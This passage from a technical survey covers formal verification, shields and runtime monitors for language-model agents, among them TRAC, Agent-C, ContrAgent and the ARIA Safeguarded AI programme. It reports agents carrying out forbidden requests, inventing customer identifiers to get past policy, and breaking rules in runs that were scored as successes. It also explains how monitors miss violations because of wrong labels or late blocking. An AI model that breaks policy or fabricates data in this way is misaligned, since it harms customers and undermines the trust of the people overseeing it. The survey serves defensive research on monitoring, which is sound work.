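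Until recently, such certificates covered only simple goals, such as reaching a target or avoiding danger. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) gave the first certificate for omega-regular properties, the class that Büchi automata can describe, which includes all of LTL. It proves that a property holds with probability 1. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended this to other probabilities, using the product of the system with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Their algorithms require polynomial inequalities that describe both the environment and the controller, and nobody has such a description of a language model that answers customers.

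Certificates avoid the trillion cells, but the solver can become the bottleneck. *Training with Hard Constraints* notes that solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows, and that some return false counterexamples, which lead to unnecessary retraining. If training never finds a certificate, the policy may still be safe.

### Shields

A shield enforces a rule without requiring a proof about the policy. At each step, it checks whether the policy's chosen action is permitted, meaning that the agent can still meet the specification after taking it. If not, the shield substitutes a permitted action. For the refund agent, a shield for Q2 would block "pay" until the Q2 automaton reaches "approved". In an overdue case, the agent would have to ask the supervisor again. With the shield, the agent would obey Q2 in every run, whatever the network had learned, so engineers would only need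 to verify the shield.

How much a shield needs to know about the environment depends on the rule:

- For Q2, it needs only the automaton's current state and correct labels, because the agent controls its own payments.
- For Q1 and Q3 (no payment at or after closure) together, it also needs to know whether customers can write again after closure. If they can, the only safe course is never to close a case.
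- For a limit on the probability of a violation, it needs the probabilities in the world model.

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trains a policy with the strictest kind of shield, which replaces any action that does not give the patient the best possible chance of survival. The environment is a model of sepsis treatment in intensive care, with 717 states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. Identifying the best actions required solving the whole model first, which already gives an optimal policy. Gross trained a network anyway because it takes 47 clinical measurements as input and might handle patients who don't match any of the 717 states.

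### What a correct proof can miss

The sepsis network also shows how far a world model can be from reality. In the model, patients survive with probability 0.8751 under the trained policy, the highest any policy can reach. But the model was built from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, and it reduces all patients to 716 typical conditions. Gross found that in 93.4% of the states, the input the network relied on most was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. This is optimal in the model but could fail in a hospital with different habits. Gross warns against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

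A model can also end before the point where a policy fails. In the taxi experiments, Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them in a model with a third job. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The original results were correct but covered only the first two jobs.

The specification can be flawed even when the model is accurate. One task in the language-model experiments by Gross and colleagues was to cross a frozen lake without falling into the water. A conventionally trained policy fell in with probability 0.18, while Mistral 7B did so with probability 0. But the Markov chain for Mistral contained only four positions, and the shortest route to the goal has seven, so Mistral met the specification without ever crossing the lake. It would have failed a requirement to reach the goal without falling in.

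Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen, but they don't require it to be perfect. The intervals in the refund example do this for unknown probabilities, because the result holds as long as the true values lie within the intervals. This works well for uncertainty about known events, but it doesn't help with an event that nobody put into the model, such as a customer claiming the same refund through a second account.

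### The Safeguarded AI proposal

David Dalrymple turned these ideas into a plan for controlling very capable AI. An isolated AI system would design a much smaller policy network and prove that the network satisfies a probabilistic temporal specification in a model of the relevant part of the world. People would deploy only policies whose proofs had passed an independent check. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

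Critics objected that the state space of any realistic world model would be far too large. A tool like COOL-MC has to query the network in every reachable state. If there are too many, it must either stop when time runs out and miss some states, or group states together and depend on the quality of the grouping.

Dalrymple replied that interval MDPs can give valid limits in finite time, even for a model with uncountably many states. The limits might be too wide to justify confidence in a policy, but then nobody would deploy it, and the plan would fail without causing harm. In the refund example, a company that requires 0.8 would reject the policy because the calculation guarantees only 0.71. Dalrymple agreed with part of the objection. He did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and thought powerful AI would have to help search for proofs, which might combine several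 kinds of argument. He thought the hardest part was creating a framework for building the world model from smaller pieces.

The reply shows that grouping states need not make the result unreliable, provided that the intervals contain the true values. It does not show that the limits would ever be tight enough to approve a useful policy. AI can plausibly help find tighter limits, because a small, trusted program can check a certificate regardless of who found it. But no program can check a world model against reality in the same way, so people would still have to judge whether the model leaves anything out.

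In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was advancing faster than expected and that many abilities the programme had planned to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems.

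Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann states that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such a "gatekeeper" is now less likely to come in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As of November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

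These reasons concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the change does not settle the dispute about state spaces. But it moves the work to an easier setting, because engineers can describe what a program should do on a computer far more completely than how a hospital or a customer will behave. Ammann still plans to develop neural certificates and probabilistic temporal specifications, and hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

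## Monitoring and enforcing temporal rules on language-model agents

It is hard to prove anything in advance about a language-model agent that calls tools. Its next action depends on the whole conversation so far, customers and websites supply part of that conversation, and the company running the agent often has no access to the model's weights. The alternative is to check each run as it happens with a monitor, a program that reads the run step by step and reports whether a specification is met, broken or still undecided. A monitor needs no world model, but its verdict applies only to the run it has read.

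Dantas and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each approach. One tool in their review verifies workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it needs a graph fixed in advance, and an agent usually plans as it goes. A monitor can follow a plan made this way, but it cannot account for actions the model has not yet generated.

### Met, broken or still open

After each step, a monitor gives one of three verdicts on a formula:

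- **met**, if every continuation of the run satisfies the formula
- **broken**, if no continuation does
- **still open**, otherwise

Some verdicts can never occur during a run, however long it lasts.

| Requirement | When can it be met? | When can it be broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: a payment after every request | never, because another request may come | never, because the agent may still pay |
| Q2: no payment before the first approval | at the first approval | at a payment before any approval |
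| Q3: no payment at or after closure | never, because a forbidden payment may still come | at a payment at or after closure |
| Q4: the agent eventually closes the case | at closure | never, because the agent may still close it |

Q1 is a liveness property, so a monitor that waits for a "broken" verdict will never report an unpaid customer.

Q1 therefore needs a second check when the run ends. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, also records whether an open rule would pass if the run stopped now. Q1 would fail after {r}, when its automaton is in the "payment owed" state, and pass after {r},{a},{p}, when it is in the "nothing owed" state.

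Checking the rules one by one can also miss dead ends such as {r},{c}, where the agent closes the case while it still owes a payment. At that point Q1 and Q3 are each still open, but a monitor for Q1 ∧ Q3 should report "broken".

### TRAC: a model labels, a program reasons

TRAC, the system presented in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), divides the work between a language model and a conventional program. The model reads each step and decides which propositions are true. The program then updates the formula by progression, which leaves only what later steps must satisfy. It reports "broken" if this remainder becomes false and "met" if it becomes true, and it lists the steps that changed the formula. Because TRAC keeps formulas instead of building an automaton, an engineer can add or remove a rule during a run.

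A simpler method is to give a language model the log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this kind of "judge" with TRAC on logs from three text environments:

- In IPC-Trucks, a truck delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1.
- In TextWorld, the agent cooks a meal. One rule requires it to examine each item in the step after picking it up.
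- In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out a measurement with a thermometer. One rule requires it to go through any door in the step after opening it.

TRAC consistently had the best F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the real violations and raises few false alarms. With a small model as the labeller, it matched or beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, so their errors probably came mainly from misjudging the order of events rather than from recognising the events.

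The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from running TRAC itself on perfect labels. If a formula did not match its English rule, a judge that followed the English would lose points for the mismatch and TRAC would not.

The version of TRAC in these tests also restarts a rule after every verdict, to count repeated violations. This would cause a false alarm for Q2 on the correct run {r},{a},{p},{c}, because the approval makes Q2 "met", the rule restarts, and the payment in the next step then looks unapproved. Restarting only after violations would avoid this, as would using a proposition "approved so far" that stays true after the approval.

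A second set of tests used artificial logs, in which each step described things like a red oval next to a deer. The judges had to decide whether a log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A happens and B happens later. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events.

| What increased | Smaller models | Frontier models |
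|---|---|---|
| Steps between the events, from 1 to 1,000 | began to fail on the simple rule at about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing | accurate on the simple rule, worse on the complex one |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | worse even on simple rules | worse on complex rules |
| Number of things described in each step | worse even on the simple rule | accurate on the simple rule, worse on the complex one |

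Neither more precise English nor adding the formula reliably helped. Progression doesn't have this difficulty, because the formula left to satisfy is the same after a thousand irrelevant steps as after one. Alamdari and colleagues did not run TRAC on these logs, since it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

The tested models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025 and worked without tools. Current models would probably do better, and a model that can run code could write its own monitor. The results are a reason to leave the temporal reasoning to a program, whether a person or a model writes it.

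### What wrong labels do to a verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's "met" and "broken" verdicts are always correct if the labelling function never assigns a false proposition or misses a true one.

The theorem does not guarantee the earliest possible verdict. After {r},{c}, the remainder of Q1 ∧ Q3 includes both F p and G ¬p. A program that doesn't recognise these as contradictory will keep reporting "still open". Two ordinary rules produce this case here, although Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications.

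Imperfect labels are a more serious problem. If the labeller misses an approval, the next payment looks like a violation of Q2. If it reports an approval that never happened, Q2 counts as met for the rest of the run, so the monitor will not detect any later unapproved payment. The table gives the share of correct labels for four of the six models tested.

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
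|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which is true on ScienceWorld but overstates the results on IPC-Trucks. The larger models scored only one or two percentage points higher than the smallest on IPC-Trucks, so the weaker labelling there is probably due to the prompt or the propositions rather than a lack of ability.

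Even a small labeling error rate adds up over a run. If a verdict depends on 20 labels and errors are independent, all 20 are correct about two-thirds of the time at 98% accuracy, and less than 1% of the time at 78%. Not every wrong label changes a verdict, but the theorem no longer applies to a run that contains one. Computing labels from tool calls and database records is therefore safer where possible. The refund agent's payments can be read directly from the payment system, but a proposition such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly" still needs a model.

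### Predicting violations

TRAC can also intervene before a rule breaks. At each step, it samples several possible continuations, looks three steps ahead and estimates the probability of a violation. If the probability exceeds a threshold, it does one of three things:

- **Resample:** generate five possible outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Remind:** add the remaining obligation to the prompt in ordinary language.
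- **Switch:** take the next output from a copy of the model whose prompt contains only the rules and not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The size of the reduction varied, and no method guarantees that the agent will obey a rule. Sampling the continuations also requires many extra calls to the model.

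### Agent-C: checking each call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a stricter system called Agent-C, which blocks any tool call that would make it impossible to satisfy the rules. Its rule language has five basic forms:

- **Forall:** every call to a tool meets some condition.
- **Exists:** at least one call to a tool meets some condition.
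- **Before:** a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another.
- **After:** a call to one tool requires a later call to another.
- **Seq:** a call to one tool and a later call to another both occur.

If approvals are also tool calls, a version of Q2 could be

Before(pay(case = x), True, approve(case = y), x == y)

Every payment then needs an approval for the same case at an earlier step, which makes the rule stricter than Q2. The conditions can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the company's database. In one of the paper's examples, the agent may look up an order only after identifying a customer, and only if the database lists that customer as the order's owner.

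Agent-C checks a call in four steps:

1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. A program adds the call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic.
3. The Z3 solver looks for some way to finish the run that satisfies all the rules.
4. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the program discards the call and the model tries again.

The solver checks all the rules together, so it would reject a closure while a payment is owed. But it can choose any continuation of the run, including events that the agent does not control. After {r}, it finds the ending {a},{p} even if the supervisor is away. The check therefore shows that the rules are still compatible with the run so far, not that the agent has a winning strategy.

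Kamath and colleagues prove that if an Agent-C run ends normally, it satisfies the rules. If the model stops before meeting all its obligations, the run ends in an error state, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem therefore rules out an unapproved payment but doesn't guarantee that the customer gets paid.

The evaluation of Agent-C used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a policy document while it changes records in a database. In this evaluation, a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking the policy. With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in 100% of runs.

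| Model and domain | Followed the policy without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
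| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Full compliance follows from the theorem, so the 100% result mainly confirms that the program works. The improvement in task success is more informative, since blocking might have stopped agents from finishing. The improvement was large for the small models and between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

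Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29.4% of the retail runs. With Agent-C, no model did so in any run.

All these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may follow the policy more often without enforcement, leaving less room for improvement. Agent-C's guarantee depends on the rules but not on which model it controls. Dantas and colleagues give the claim of perfect compliance their lowest certainty rating because it rests on two studies in narrow domains.

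### The "verifier tax"

The review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study on the same benchmark that seems to contradict Agent-C's result. In that study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this the verifier tax and explain that blocked agents look for other unsafe ways to reach their goal.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "verifier tax" mainly for the extra computation, since agents with a verifier needed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, rather than a solver, and was prompted to check each action against the policy. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the policy rules.

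| Model and domain | All successes, without → with verifier | Safe successes, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe successes were already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not reduce them in any of the four settings. These figures show that this verifier failed to make unsafe agents safe, but they do not support the claim in Dantas and colleagues' ratings that enforcement reduces safe success.

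The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one retail task, the customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. This agent had no verifier, so it was not reacting to a blocked action when it invented the details. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail runs contained a violation of this kind.

This is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94% of unsafe actions, a figure from the same model and domain. The system accepted an action after three consecutive rejections, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs with a verifier. The verifier probably approved most of the invented identifiers, because the text did not show where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues propose that a program instead reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result.

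The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Agent-C | *The Verifier Tax* |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | solver with formal rules | the same language model as the agent |
| Evidence | tool calls, their results and the database | the text of the conversation |
| After repeated rejections | returns an error and does not run the call | runs the last proposed call |
| Agents | Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B |
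| Simulated customer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the studies also define violations differently. But Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model Sah and colleagues used, and its safe success in retail rose from 11.3% to 42.1% with Agent-C, so weak agents alone do not explain the verifier's failure. Neither study compared both kinds of checker on the same agents, which would show how much the checker matters.

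### Finding violations in recorded runs

A monitor can also be run on old logs to test how well it detects violations without the effects of blocking actions. ContrAgent writes each rule as an assume-guarantee contract, so its report shows whether the agent broke a rule or the environment broke an assumption. ContrAgent computes its labels without a language model.

The paper tests detection on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score of 91.8% was higher than GPT-4o's 74.4% and slightly above the human baseline of about 89%, although a judge based on Gemini 2 did better. The records ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what a message meant, which its rules about tool calls could not capture.

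On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, ContrAgent found many violations in runs that the benchmark counts as successes. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never completed a task four times without breaking a rule. Most of these violations were minor. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. The number of broken rules is therefore a poor measure of harm unless someone ranks the rules by severity.

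The other study of recorded runs got weaker results. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval", covering deletions, payments and similar actions. They applied the rules to two public collections of attacks on agents:

| Collection | Attacks detected | Harmless runs that raised an alarm |
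|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | contains no harmless runs |

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules detected 97.4% of the successful attacks but also raised an alarm in 79.2% of the harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals (a), so Q2 forbids every payment and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the agent pays. The temporal reasoning was not at fault, since three independent monitoring programs raised the same 347 alarms on STAC.

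The logs have no timestamps either, so a monitor cannot check a rule such as "approval within the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that future logs should record.

Their first version also mislabelled some tools, even though a simple program did the labelling instead of a language model. The program searched tool names for words that indicate approval, including "ack" for "acknowledge", which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. It also labelled some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms.

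An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which would still be in time if the monitor could block the call.

### When blocking strands the agent

Blocking a forbidden step leaves the agent's task unfinished. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the agent tries to pay without approval. The monitor blocks the payment, which prevents a violation of Q2, but Q1 still requires the agent to pay. If the agent only repeats the same call or gives up, the customer never gets the refund, which violates Q1.

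Blocking too late can be worse. If the agent closes the case while it owes a payment, a monitor that checks each rule separately allows the closure. The monitor must then block every later payment under Q3, so the agent can no longer satisfy Q1. The monitor should have blocked the closure, as Agent-C would.

How often blocking stops an agent from finishing its task depends on what the agent does next. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, counting unsafe successes, 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither, so a single rejection made little difference. But only one of the 28 runs with three rejections in a row succeeded. In each of these runs, all three rejections had the same reason, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

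When ContrAgent rejects an action, it names the rule and, where possible, the action that must come first, such as asking for approval. Before a session ends, it also lists every open obligation and prompts the agent to meet it. Its live test used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, which covers seven areas of customer service.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
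|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge and ContrAgent blocked the same number of forbidden tasks, but the judge also stopped most of the permitted ones. The test did not separate the effect of ContrAgent's more accurate rules from that of its messages, so the benefit may come as much from the rules as from the messages. The messages do not always work. In the healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving an explanation, although it could have.

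Recovery was also common in simulated medical evacuation and supply missions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about four in five runs with a blocked action still reached an outcome that followed the rules.

If the supervisor never answers, no message can help. The agent can only wait, and Q1 fails when the run ends. ContrAgent lets a rule refer a blocked call to a person, and the refund agent needs a similar arrangement for any run that would otherwise end with a payment owed.
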